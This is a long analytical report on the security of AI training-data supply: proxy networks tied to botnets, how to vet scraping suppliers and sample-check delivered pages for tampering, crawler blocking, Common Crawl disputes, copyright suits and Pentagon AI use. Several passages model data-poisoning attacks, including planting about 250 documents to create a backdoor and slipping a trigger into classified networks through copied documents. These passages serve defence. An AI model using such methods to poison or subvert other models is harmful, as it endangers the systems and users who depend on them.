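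Bright Data didn't respond to Krebs's questions. It says on its sales page for AI companies, *The web data infrastructure built for AI labs*, that it obtains IP addresses through transparent, opt-in partnerships and verifies what customers use them for. The proxy companies that Spur named all say that they check customers' identities and block customers from reaching other devices in the home. These are the companies' own assurances, but a buyer can test some of them, since buchodi downloaded Bright Data's list of partner apps from a web address that required no password.

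### Networks built on infected devices

Other residential proxies run on botnets, groups of devices that someone has infected and controls remotely. A website can't easily tell the difference, because in both cases the request comes from a home IP address. In 2026, the FBI issued an advisory on how people can keep their devices out of criminals' proxy networks.

In January 2026 Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that this cut the pool of available devices by millions, and that state-sponsored hackers had used the network to hide where their attacks came from.

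NetNut gained many customers after that. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to it, two weeks after three security firms connected it to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, describes the devices as mostly unbranded television boxes that came with proxy software or required users to install it. In one week in June, Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers, including espionage groups, using connections it suspected were NetNut's.

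Alarum denies running a botnet and says users consent to sharing their connections. Researchers who tested the apps found no clear consent, according to Security Affairs' *Law enforcememt operation disrupted Malicious Residential Proxy Networks NetNut*. After the seizure, Alarum promised to cooperate with the authorities and said neither the FBI nor any other agency had formally contacted it. It suspended traffic for several days to investigate, and its shares fell by more than 70%. A seizure isn't a conviction, so an analyst should describe NetNut as a network that the FBI and several security firms link to a botnet, and record Alarum's denial.

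Seven months before the seizure, Alarum's chief executive called its platform "critical infrastructure for the world's leading AI labs", without naming any lab. That was a sales claim from a company with $13 million in quarterly revenue. But if some AI labs bought from NetNut, and the security firms are right about Popa, some of the pages those labs collected probably passed through hijacked devices.

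According to an October 2025 story summarised in Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives*, the operators of Aisuru, a botnet known for knocking websites offline, had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of infected devices as proxies. Experts told Krebs that a glut of such proxies was feeding large-scale data collection for AI projects. This is reasonable evidence that botnets supply proxies for some AI data collection, but it doesn't identify a frontier developer as a buyer.

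Shutting down one network doesn't remove the demand. Google found that operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. A provider with a clean network could therefore send a customer's requests through a dirty one when it runs short of capacity. Subcontracting appears to be ordinary. In MarketBeat's *Alarum Technologies Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Alarum's chief executive says that part of the work for its two largest customers initially relied on third-party partners.

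### What to check before buying

| Check | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and jurisdiction | Names of major shareholders, and notice before control changes | An owner the supplier won't name |
| Origin of addresses | Partner apps, consent screens and every network it resells | No answer about resold networks |
| Integrity of pages | The original response, capture time and route for each page | Cleaned text only |
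| What the supplier learns | Limits on how long it keeps request logs and who sees them | Logs kept indefinitely |
| Other customers | Rules for accepting customers, and the countries they are in | Anonymous sign-up |
| Lawsuits | Pending cases, and who pays if someone sues the customer | A refusal to cover the customer's costs |

A supplier's ownership needs checking more than once. Alarum has no controlling shareholder, and after the seizure its market value fell to about NIS 50 million, less than half of its annual revenue. At that price, a hostile state could afford to buy a large stake through an intermediary and gain influence over a company that had worked for AI labs. A supplier's home government can order it to cooperate, but foreign governments can still disrupt it, as the FBI did when it seized an Israeli company's domains.

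A supplier can learn a lot about a lab's plans from its orders. The requested sites show which subjects the lab wants to improve, and the volume can reveal when it is preparing a training run. Alarum's chief executive told investors that demand shifts, sometimes from one week to the next, as labs refresh datasets and test new architectures. In March 2026 management again linked the company's quarterly results to AI customers' development cycles, according to MarketBeat (2026). If a supplier's sales staff can see those cycles, so can a spy who gets into its systems, and the spy would also learn which sites the lab values and therefore where to plant text. Splitting orders between suppliers limits what any one of them can infer, but it gives more companies some knowledge of the lab's plans.

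Every large provider has foreign customers, so they aren't a reason to reject a supplier. Alarum, for example, reported repeat orders from "a major global e-commerce platform in Asia" alongside its work for AI labs. It matters more whether staff who serve one customer can see another's orders. How strictly a supplier screens customers also matters, because criminals on the same network can get its addresses blocked. Massive, a US proxy firm, says it turns away 69% of potential customers. Buyers can compare other suppliers with that figure, although no outsider has confirmed it.

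Lawsuits can reveal a supplier's customers, as they did with Meta and X, or stop it from operating. CTech reports that federal courts dismissed both companies' complaints against Bright Data in 2024, and takes this to mean that collecting anything visible without a login is lawful. Bright Data agrees, and in *‘It should also be accessible to AI’* (Dina, 2026) its communications director tells publishers to use a login if they want to keep AI out. But the 2024 decisions were trial-court rulings, which don't bind other courts, and newer complaints use a different argument.

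In October 2025 Reddit sued Oxylabs, the search-scraping firm SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity, among others, and in December Google sued SerpApi. Both complaints allege that the scrapers bypassed technical barriers protecting Google's search results. US copyright law can forbid such bypassing even when anyone may read the results for free. A win for Reddit or Google would therefore threaten the sale of search results and unblocking services more than the sale of archives from open sites. A buyer should check the latest rulings in both cases before signing a long contract. On 2 November 2026 *The New York Times* and three other US newspapers also sued Brave, which makes a browser and search engine, over scraping.

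Investors can also sue these companies. Pomerantz LLP's *INVESTOR ALERT* (2026) announced a class action against Alarum in September. Such a case can drain a small company's money while customers still depend on the company, even though the case has nothing to do with the quality of the data.

### Testing the delivered pages

Nothing in the public record on NetNut, IPIDEA, Aisuru or Bright Data shows a provider tampering with training data. The accusations concern hijacked devices, weak consent and hidden traffic. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer that discovered altered pages would have little reason to announce it, and a developer that never compared its scraped pages with the originals wouldn't know they had been altered.

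To spot-check a provider's data, a developer can draw a random sample of pages after delivery, so the provider can't know in advance which ones will be tested, and fetch each page again by a second route. It can then extract the text of both versions with the same tool and compare them.

If a share q of the delivered pages has been altered, the chance that a sample of n pages contains at least one of them is:

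1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To make that chance 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is close to 3/q when q is small.

| Share of pages altered | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

These sample sizes assume that the developer can fetch every sampled page again and recognises every alteration. If it detects only 60% of altered pages, q in the formula becomes 0.6q, and the sample needed for a 0.1% alteration rate grows from 2,995 pages to about 5,000.

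Checking a random sample of pages works well against a provider that alters pages wholesale, but badly against a careful attacker who alters only a few. If 2,995 sampled pages are all clean, a developer can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the delivery was altered. But 0.1% of a billion-page delivery is a million pages, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 250 altered pages among a billion, the developer would need to check about 12 million pages.

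Sampling by subject helps if the developer can guess the target. Suppose all 250 altered pages are among a million about one territorial dispute. A random sample of about 12,000 pages on that subject would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A developer could split its budget between a few sensitive subjects and the whole delivery.

Most of the work comes from harmless differences. News sites update stories, shops change prices, and many sites show different text in different countries. If 20% of unaltered pages differ between two fetches, a check of 2,995 pages will turn up about 600 differences, of which perhaps three are real alterations when q is 0.1%. Comparing the overall rate of differences with a normal rate won't reveal the alterations, because chance alone moves that rate by about 0.7 percentage points in a sample of this size. Someone has to inspect the individual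 differences. Fetching both versions within minutes of each other and from the same country reduces the number to inspect, as does ignoring menus, dates and prices.

The website may also be responsible for a difference between the provider's copy of a page and the developer's. Some sites, including the tarpits whose output reached Common Crawl, feed decoy pages to AI crawlers. A provider using a residential IP address could then deliver the real page while the developer's own crawler receives a decoy. A third fetch through an ordinary browser can help show which version human readers see.

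A second, independent way to fetch a page is hardest to find for the pages that matter most, because developers often buy pages that their own crawlers can't get. A second provider works only if it doesn't resell the first one's network. For older pages, the developer can look for a Common Crawl capture from about the same date. If neither option is available, staff can open a few hundred pages by hand, which is enough to detect an alteration rate of about 1%.

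## Preparing for the loss of web data

Even a supplier whose pages pass every check can stop delivering them. Web data can become unavailable in several ways, some of which also prevent developers from using the pages they already have.

| Event | What developers lose | Can they still use older copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Websites block crawlers | New and updated pages from those sites | Yes |
| A network company changes its default settings | The same, but from many sites at once | Yes |
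| Publishers have pages removed from an archive | The archive's copy, or an easy way to find it | Yes, if they downloaded it earlier |
| A court restricts copying | The right to use the text | Perhaps not |
| Common Crawl runs out of money | All later snapshots | Yes, while someone pays for storage |
| Common Crawl loses its host | The main copy of the archive | Only what others have copied |

### How many sites block crawlers

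Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *Consent in Crisis*. They studied about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three corpora. They collected monthly archived copies of each site's robots.txt file up to April 2024.

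In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from domains that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest domains it was 20% to 33%.

No single developer lost the 5% of the web's training text often described as lost, because that figure counted a domain as restricted if it barred any one of the organisations. Among the largest domains in C4, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for those that barred Common Crawl and 1.0% for those that barred Google's search crawler. The restrictions also applied only to future visits, so a developer could keep using older copies. However, OpenAI says it tries to apply current robots.txt rules to public datasets too.

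More recent studies count websites instead of tokens, so they can't show whether the trend continued. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited sites. Two smaller surveys from 2026, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* and one by Thunderbit, come from companies that sell scraping tools.

| Survey | Sample | Sites that bar Common Crawl | Sites that bar OpenAI's GPTBot |
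|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top million sites | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Thunderbit, 2026 | 7,248 of the top 10,000 sites | 16.3% | 15.8% |

The samples probably explain most of the differences. Popular sites block crawlers more often, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a quarter of the top thousand sites barred GPTBot. Thunderbit also left out sites whose robots.txt it couldn't read.

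News sites block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. *The AI Crawler Block Index*, by the scraping vendor HasData, reports that in July 2026, 56.4% of 1,148 news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of the top 10,000 sites. HasData also requested pages from 250 news sites under different names. When it used the name of an ordinary browser, 77.2% of the sites returned a page, compared with 37.6% when it used the name of Common Crawl's crawler. Sites that verify a crawler's identity might respond differently to the real one.

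Counts based on robots.txt may now understate the loss of web data. Between July and September 2026, the share of news sites whose robots.txt barred GPTBot fell from 50.5% to 46.9%, but the share that served a page to a request using GPTBot's name also fell, from 54.2% to 47.2%.

Common Crawl's snapshots have shrunk as well, from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025 to 2.20 billion in November 2026. Since Common Crawl decides how many pages to fetch, the drop isn't good evidence of blocking.

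### One company's default settings

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and can block crawlers before they reach a site. More than 20% of web domains use it, according to *Your site, your rules*, a post by Lee and Becker on the company's blog. A change to Cloudflare's default settings can therefore affect a large part of every developer's supply of web data on the same day.

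In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking known AI crawlers by default and asking the owners of new domains whether to let them in (Roth, *Cloudflare will now block AI crawlers by default*). It also let some publishers charge crawlers for each page. A crawler that hasn't paid receives a 402 "Payment Required" code instead of the page. By that December, Cloudflare had counted 416 billion blocked requests (askstudies, *Cloudflare*, 2025). A crawler may request the same page many times, so this count doesn't measure how many pages developers missed.

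Paid access did not become the main way for AI developers to get web pages. In HasData's July 2026 test, 10.9% of the sites that barred GPTBot demanded payment. That same month, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land, Cloudflare replaced per-page charges with a scheme that pays publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. The new scheme gives developers no obvious way to buy pages for pretraining.

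Cloudflare also announced stricter defaults for 15 September 2026. New sites would automatically block training crawlers on pages with advertising. Googlebot and Bingbot, which collect pages for both search and training, would count as training crawlers on any site that had chosen to block training. This would have removed much of the advantage that Google and Microsoft get from their search engines.

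In August Cloudflare softened the plan. New sites that earn money from advertising would disallow training by default but allow search crawlers that meet certain disclosure conditions. Other new sites would have no restrictions by default. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* reports that Cloudflare moved existing sites to the new no-training setting on that date.

As a side effect, the switch removed a Cloudflare-written notice against AI training from sites' robots.txt files. HasData had found the notice in archived files from 118 sites. On 16 September none of them had it, though most of those HasData tested still blocked GPTBot. A single company had changed the stated policy of the Smithsonian, Bellingcat, *National Review* and others, apparently without any of them editing a file. The change made the sites look more open to AI training, but Cloudflare could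 close sites just as quickly.

Publishers that have blocked AI crawlers have a reason to let them back in. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking the crawlers.

### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation of Common Crawl by Alex Reisner. According to a summary by PPC Land, Reisner found millions of articles from subscription news sites in the archive. Many of these sites send the complete article and then run code in the reader's browser to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the full text.

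Reisner also found articles that publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove. *The New York Times* made its request in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, followed a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". But the file dates showed no sign of changes to the archive's content files since 2016. The public search tool reported "no captures" of nytimes.com for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained articles from the site.

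Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organisation lies to publishers, goes behind paywalls or evades access restrictions. Skrenta also explained that editing the archive's files after publication would break their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools.

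The two accounts of the paywalls are compatible. The crawler didn't log in or break through anything, but it still collected text that publishers meant only for subscribers. On removal, the reply largely confirms Reisner's finding that the old pages are still there. It doesn't explain the 50% figure, which may have referred to entries in the search index.

For security, the permanence of Common Crawl's files matters more than the paywalls. If Common Crawl can't remove a newspaper article from an old snapshot, it can't remove a poisoned page either. It can only warn users, who then have to delete the page from their own copies.

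Common Crawl already has a system for such warnings. In September 2025, seven weeks before the investigation appeared, it published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, so users would know which material owners wanted excluded (Common Crawl, 2025). One entry, from the US trade group News/Media Alliance, now covers more than 900 news sites.

Publishers have since asked for much more. In April 2026 a group of 20, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* lists the group's demands, including deletion on request and terms of use that forbid AI training. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Its lawyers are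 also considering whether Common Crawl misled publishers about removals, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026).

Common Crawl declined to comment on that letter. In an earlier submission to the British government, it argued that whoever trains a model, not the archive, should apply the opt-outs. No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl. If one sued and won a deletion order, Common Crawl would have to rewrite files that mix pages from many sites, or withdraw them. FineWeb and other datasets derived from Common Crawl would still contain the deleted text.

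### What a court ruling could change

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and AI companies rely on this when they train on protected text. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Another federal judge in the state ruled for Meta that month because the writers suing it had shown too little harm to their market, but he said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

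*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, an appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court held that this wasn't fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle whether a developer may train a language model on web pages.

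The main cases against OpenAI could come closer to an answer. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) reported that suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. They are before a court in New York, where the Third Circuit's decisions aren't binding. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 113 suits against AI companies by late May, and Copyhype (2026) reported in June that nearly 400 local newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

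Batliner (2026), in *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta*, identifies two issues that could decide such cases: whether the company obtained the text unlawfully, and whether the copyright owners can show harm to their market. The first issue makes it legally important how a developer obtained a page. An article licensed from a publisher could have a different legal status from an identical copy taken from an archive.

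If the developers lose in court, the most likely result is higher costs, since they could settle or buy licences. But US law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. Such an order could take away text that a developer already holds, which a crawler block cannot do.

### A small budget and one main host

Many organisations use Common Crawl, but it runs on very little money. Its 2023 tax return, *Form 990-PF*, shows contributions of $1.30 million and spending of about $600,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 that year, according to PPC Land. Together, their gifts made up 39% of contributions and equalled 83% of spending.

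Skrenta described donations from AI companies and others as a small fraction of operating needs. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 accounts, but it could be true over a longer period, or if operating needs include the cost of free hosting. Skrenta also said that no donor has any control over what the archive collects, publishes or removes.

Common Crawl's accounts for 2024, as summarised by Grantable, show revenue of $1.5 million, spending of $1.3 million and assets of $1.5 million. At that rate of spending, the assets would last about 14 months with no new income. The staff has grown since 2023, so costs are probably higher now. The Elbaz family's foundation gave $500,000 in 2024, about a third of the revenue. Common Crawl could probably survive losing that money if others replaced it, and any frontier developer could pay the whole budget.

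Hosting is harder to replace at short notice. Amazon stores Common Crawl's archive for free, but it is also a frontier developer that publishers could sue. In 2026 Common Crawl put a copy of its April crawl on Hugging Face as an experiment. The complete archive takes up about 10 petabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, a second copy would cost about $2.4 million a year, which is nearly twice Common Crawl's total spending in 2024 but a small sum for a government or a large AI company.

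### Who loses when sites close

Respecting opt-outs seems to reduce a general-purpose model's performance very little. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Both sets of models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge. Performance in specialised areas such as biomedicine fell when the researchers excluded major publishers.

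The likely reason is that well-known facts appear on many sites, and some of those sites stay open. Skrenta made the same argument to Reisner about news: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." The argument is weaker when applied to an original investigation or a report from a small town, which may have only one source. The experiment also used small models, and a larger model might learn more from rare pages.

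The political makeup of a corpus can change even if it keeps its general knowledge. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings of the outlets' politics and accuracy from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Type of outlet | Share that bars GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
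| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

They also compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025. The share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the shares of hyperpartisan text rose, in relative terms, by almost 29% on the right and 19% on the left. The timing fits the spread of blocking, but the comparison doesn't prove that blocking caused the changes, because outlets also open, close and change how much they publish. News from rated outlets is a tiny part of the corpus, so a developer could restore the balance by repeating what remains or buying more.

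The same study found no general decline in quality. More than 20% of the tokens in FineWeb's educational subset from before 2024 came from domains that have since barred Common Crawl from those pages. Yet the share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. For now, other sites seem to be replacing the lost educational text.

Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions will hurt academic and non-commercial research as well as commercial AI. They probably hurt universities and open models more than large companies. Cloudflare's chief executive says that Google sees 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta. Large firms can also pay for access. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to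 licensing deals. Universities usually can't afford such deals, and a team that publishes its training data would also need permission to redistribute the articles.

Website owners mostly bar crawlers they know by name, so in 2024 the largest C4 domains that barred the smaller company Cohere held only 4.9% of the tokens, less than a fifth of the share held by those that barred OpenAI. Robots.txt files might therefore not bar an unknown university crawler, but it would have more trouble with sites that use Cloudflare, which blocks unverified bots by default.

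Open projects also depend more on Common Crawl, so blocking its crawler harms them more than it harms a company with its own crawler. They would still have the old snapshots, so they would lose coverage of recent events first and general knowledge last.

### Comparing the fallbacks

A useful fallback has to be large enough, affordable, and unlikely to fail for the same reason as the source it replaces.

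| Fallback | Size | Cost | What it protects against | What it still shares with Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror of Common Crawl | Over 250 billion pages | About $2.4 million a year at two cents per gigabyte per month | Loss of the host | All gaps, planted text and legal risks |
| Internet Archive | 835 billion pages in 2024 | Requires an agreement | Loss of Common Crawl | Blocking by publishers; dependence on a nonprofit |
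| OpenWebSearch | Pilot scale in 2025 | About €8.5 million in EU funding | Loss of a US supplier or host | Blocking by websites |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Free | Most copyright rulings and crawler blocks | Little |
| Licensing deals | Usually undisclosed | Usually undisclosed | Blocking by the publishers that sign | Some of the same articles |

A mirror of Common Crawl's archive is the easiest option to set up and the least independent. It preserves the pages already collected but gains no new ones if Common Crawl stops crawling. A mirror in another country would survive the loss of an American host, though a company using it in the United States would still be subject to American copyright law.

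The Internet Archive is the only fallback with more pages than Common Crawl, and developers can turn its collections into training text, as they did for the European corpus HPLT. However, the Archive doesn't offer its whole web archive for bulk download, and publishers have begun to treat it as another way for AI companies to get their content indirectly. Techdirt's *Internet archive stories* cites a Nieman Lab analysis that found more than 340 US local news sites limiting the Archive's access by May 2026. A developer that relied on the Archive to replace local news missing from Common Crawl could find the same pages missing there too.

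OpenWebSearch is a project by 14 European organisations to build a public index of the web on European computers. It runs its own crawl, so a technical fault or break-in at Common Crawl wouldn't affect it. Its founders designed it mainly to support search engines, and it would need much more money to supply a frontier developer. It must also respect the same robots.txt files.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais et al., 2025) is more independent than the other archives and datasets. It contains text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including old books and newspapers, government documents, scientific papers and code. It has about 2 trillion tokens, a third of the size of the Olmo 3 training mix and a fifteenth of Microsoft's 30 trillion. Much of the text is old, and scanning errors are common in old books. It would be a good legal fallback for a developer that lost a major court case, but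 a model trained on it alone would know much less about the present.

Licensing is the best way to get recent, professionally edited text, which publishers can deliver without a crawler. It does little for small sites, which have too many owners to negotiate with one by one. It can also concentrate supply again. If several developers buy from the same few news groups, an error or intrusion at one group would reach all of them through a feed they have good reason to trust.

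## Judging the national security risk and choosing remedies

A flaw in training data threatens national security only if people rely on the flawed model for work that matters. So an analyst has to know both how likely each flaw is and where government staff use the models. Much of the public record on that use comes from the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department.

### Where defence staff use several models

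The Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three may handle sensitive but unclassified data, and the military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work such as planning, policy and logistics.

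The department also wants several vendors on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May 2026, lists eight: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. The agreements cover warfighting, intelligence and office work, on networks that include one for information classified up to secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says it isn't clear how the department will use the tools.

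Having eight vendors doesn't mean having eight independent models. The press release names the companies but not the models, and TechSpot notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computing systems that models run on. At least three of the eight, OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have used Common Crawl. Of the three developers on GenAI.mil, only OpenAI has confirmed that it uses the archive, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether all three models were trained on it.

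Buying from several vendors does protect the department against losing one of them. Anthropic's Claude was due to join GenAI.mil, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless" in late August. Regardless of who was right, the department could keep using other models.

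Having several vendors also limits how many people a single flawed model reaches. If users were split evenly among three models, a flaw in only one would affect a third of users.

Models from different vendors are much less useful as second opinions when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.34 between model families, and at that level three models are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The department's stated aim is to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one seller, and it can achieve that even with models that all learned from the same web pages.

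### Rating the scenarios

The table rates four ways shared data could cause harm. An attacker's cost is low if a small group could pay it, medium if it would take a company's budget, and high if it would probably take a state agency or an insider. Detection means finding the problem before staff start using the model. The ratings are judgments, and those for complex backdoors have the least support because researchers have tested such backdoors only in small models.

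| Scenario | Attacker's cost | Models reached | Chance of detection | Harm in defence use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared backdoor from planted text | Low for a simple backdoor, unknown for a complex one | Several, if their crawls include the planted pages | Low | Low in a chatbot, high in an agent that controls important systems |
| Slow distortion by propaganda | Low, because the state publishes the text anyway | Most | Medium | Low per answer, high in foreign-language analysis |
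| Supplier compromise | Medium to high | The supplier's customers, or everyone who downloads an altered archive | Medium for wholesale changes, low for a few pages | At least as high as for a backdoor |
| Loss of access | Varies, and often there is no attacker | Open models first, then some frontier models | Nearly certain | Low at first, rising as the models' knowledge ages |

Multiplying these ratings into one score would be a mistake, because "high" isn't a fixed number of times worse than "low" and nobody knows how often hostile states attempt the first or third scenario.

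To use a backdoor, an attacker has to plant poisoned text in the training data and later get the trigger into the model's input. Outsiders can't type into a classified network, but they could put the trigger in a public document that an analyst later copies into it. If the trigger made a chatbot answer with gibberish, the user would notice and the harm would be minor, but an agent with permission to delete files could do serious damage before anyone stepped in. Isolating the network from the internet would make it harder for the agent to send out stolen data, but wouldn't stop it from deleting files. The harm therefore depends as much on the permissions staff give an agent as on the poisoned text.

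Propaganda deserves attention first because it is already in the training data. A model on a classified network presumably can't search the live web, the source of many of the false claims found in chatbot audits, but it still has whatever it learned in pretraining. The people most exposed are analysts who use models to read large amounts of text in languages where state media make up much of the web.

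A compromised supplier gives an attacker more control than planted comments do, since the attacker can rewrite whole pages after the crawler has fetched them. The number of models at risk is the least certain figure in the table, because developers keep their suppliers confidential.

Losing access to a data source is the least urgent scenario for a defence department, because a shutdown is obvious and models already in service keep working.

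### The precedent from operating systems

Security researchers had a similar argument about operating systems two decades ago. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to society. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. A worm that could infect one Windows computer could infect nearly all of them, so infections cascaded from one to the next.

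Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but if it has the same flaw as the first, one attack disables both, so guarding against attack takes a different kind of computer. For language models, a second copy of the same model adds redundancy, while a second vendor's model adds diversity only to the extent that its flaws differ from those of the first.

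The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Under that rule, a single flaw could still disable half the computers, but the other half would keep working. A similar cap on training data would achieve much less. If Common Crawl supplied only a tenth of every developer's text, that tenth could still contain 250 poisoned documents, the number that produced a simple backdoor in experiments.

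The paper had a mixed reception. Its publisher, a trade association, had already opposed Microsoft in the antitrust fight, and Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the paper appeared. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the paper and the coverage of it "strangely unsatisfactory".

Microsoft later adopted part of the idea without giving up any market share. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes the company's plan to add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista, so that an attack that worked on one copy might fail on another. Geer felt vindicated but insisted that the underlying risk hadn't changed.

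AI developers could try something similar if each trained on a different random half of the same snapshot. This would help against a small attack but do little against an attacker who had planted 1,000 documents, because each half would still contain about 500 of them.

The AI case differs from the Windows case in two ways. It is less alarming in that worms spread by themselves, whereas a flaw in one deployed model doesn't spread to another unless a developer trains the second model on the first one's output. But Microsoft could fix Windows after release. It had issued a patch for the flaw that the Slammer worm used six months before the worm struck, and the victims were those who hadn't installed it. AI developers have no equally dependable way to fix something a model learned in pretraining.

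*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) is a brief for CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University. It warns of a "digital monoculture" in AI, in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar vulnerabilities and blind spots. Corrigan cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies, as an example of the danger of relying on a few companies.

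The brief is about the AI market, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about web data. Corrigan criticizes the leading US companies for all building ever-larger language models and being caught off guard when the Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way to compete. He proposes more competition in computing power, fairer conditions for new developers and open distribution channels.

Common Crawl's free archive makes it easier for new companies to train a model, which Corrigan wants, but it also gives them all the same text. Discouraging its use might leave the country with fewer developers but more variety in their data, and it isn't obvious that this would be safer.

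### Three replies to the monoculture argument

One advantage of shared data is that anyone can inspect it, which is how researchers found the output of anti-AI tools in Common Crawl. But public access doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the data thoroughly. A Common Crawl snapshot holds more than two billion pages, and a backdoor trigger can look like ordinary text to someone who doesn't know what to search for.

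A second reply is that defending a shared source once protects everyone who uses it. Suppose 20 reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a campaign of planted text. If all 20 examine one shared archive, the chance that at least one spots it is 88%. If the same campaign has reached four developers' separate crawls and each developer employs five of the reviewers, each has a 41% chance of spotting it, and the chance that all four do is under 3%.

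This is a good argument, but it mostly supports sharing warnings. If the four developers told one another what they had found, they would be back at 88% while keeping four separate crawls. The warning also has to reach every user, because each developer has to delete the page from its own copy.

The third reply is that developers make their models different by adding private data and doing their own post-training. Private data probably helps, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much. But post-training made the Falcon and Llama models that Goel and colleagues compared agree more, and some planted behaviours survived it. A buyer should test this claim on the particular models.

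### Whether the archive favours any country

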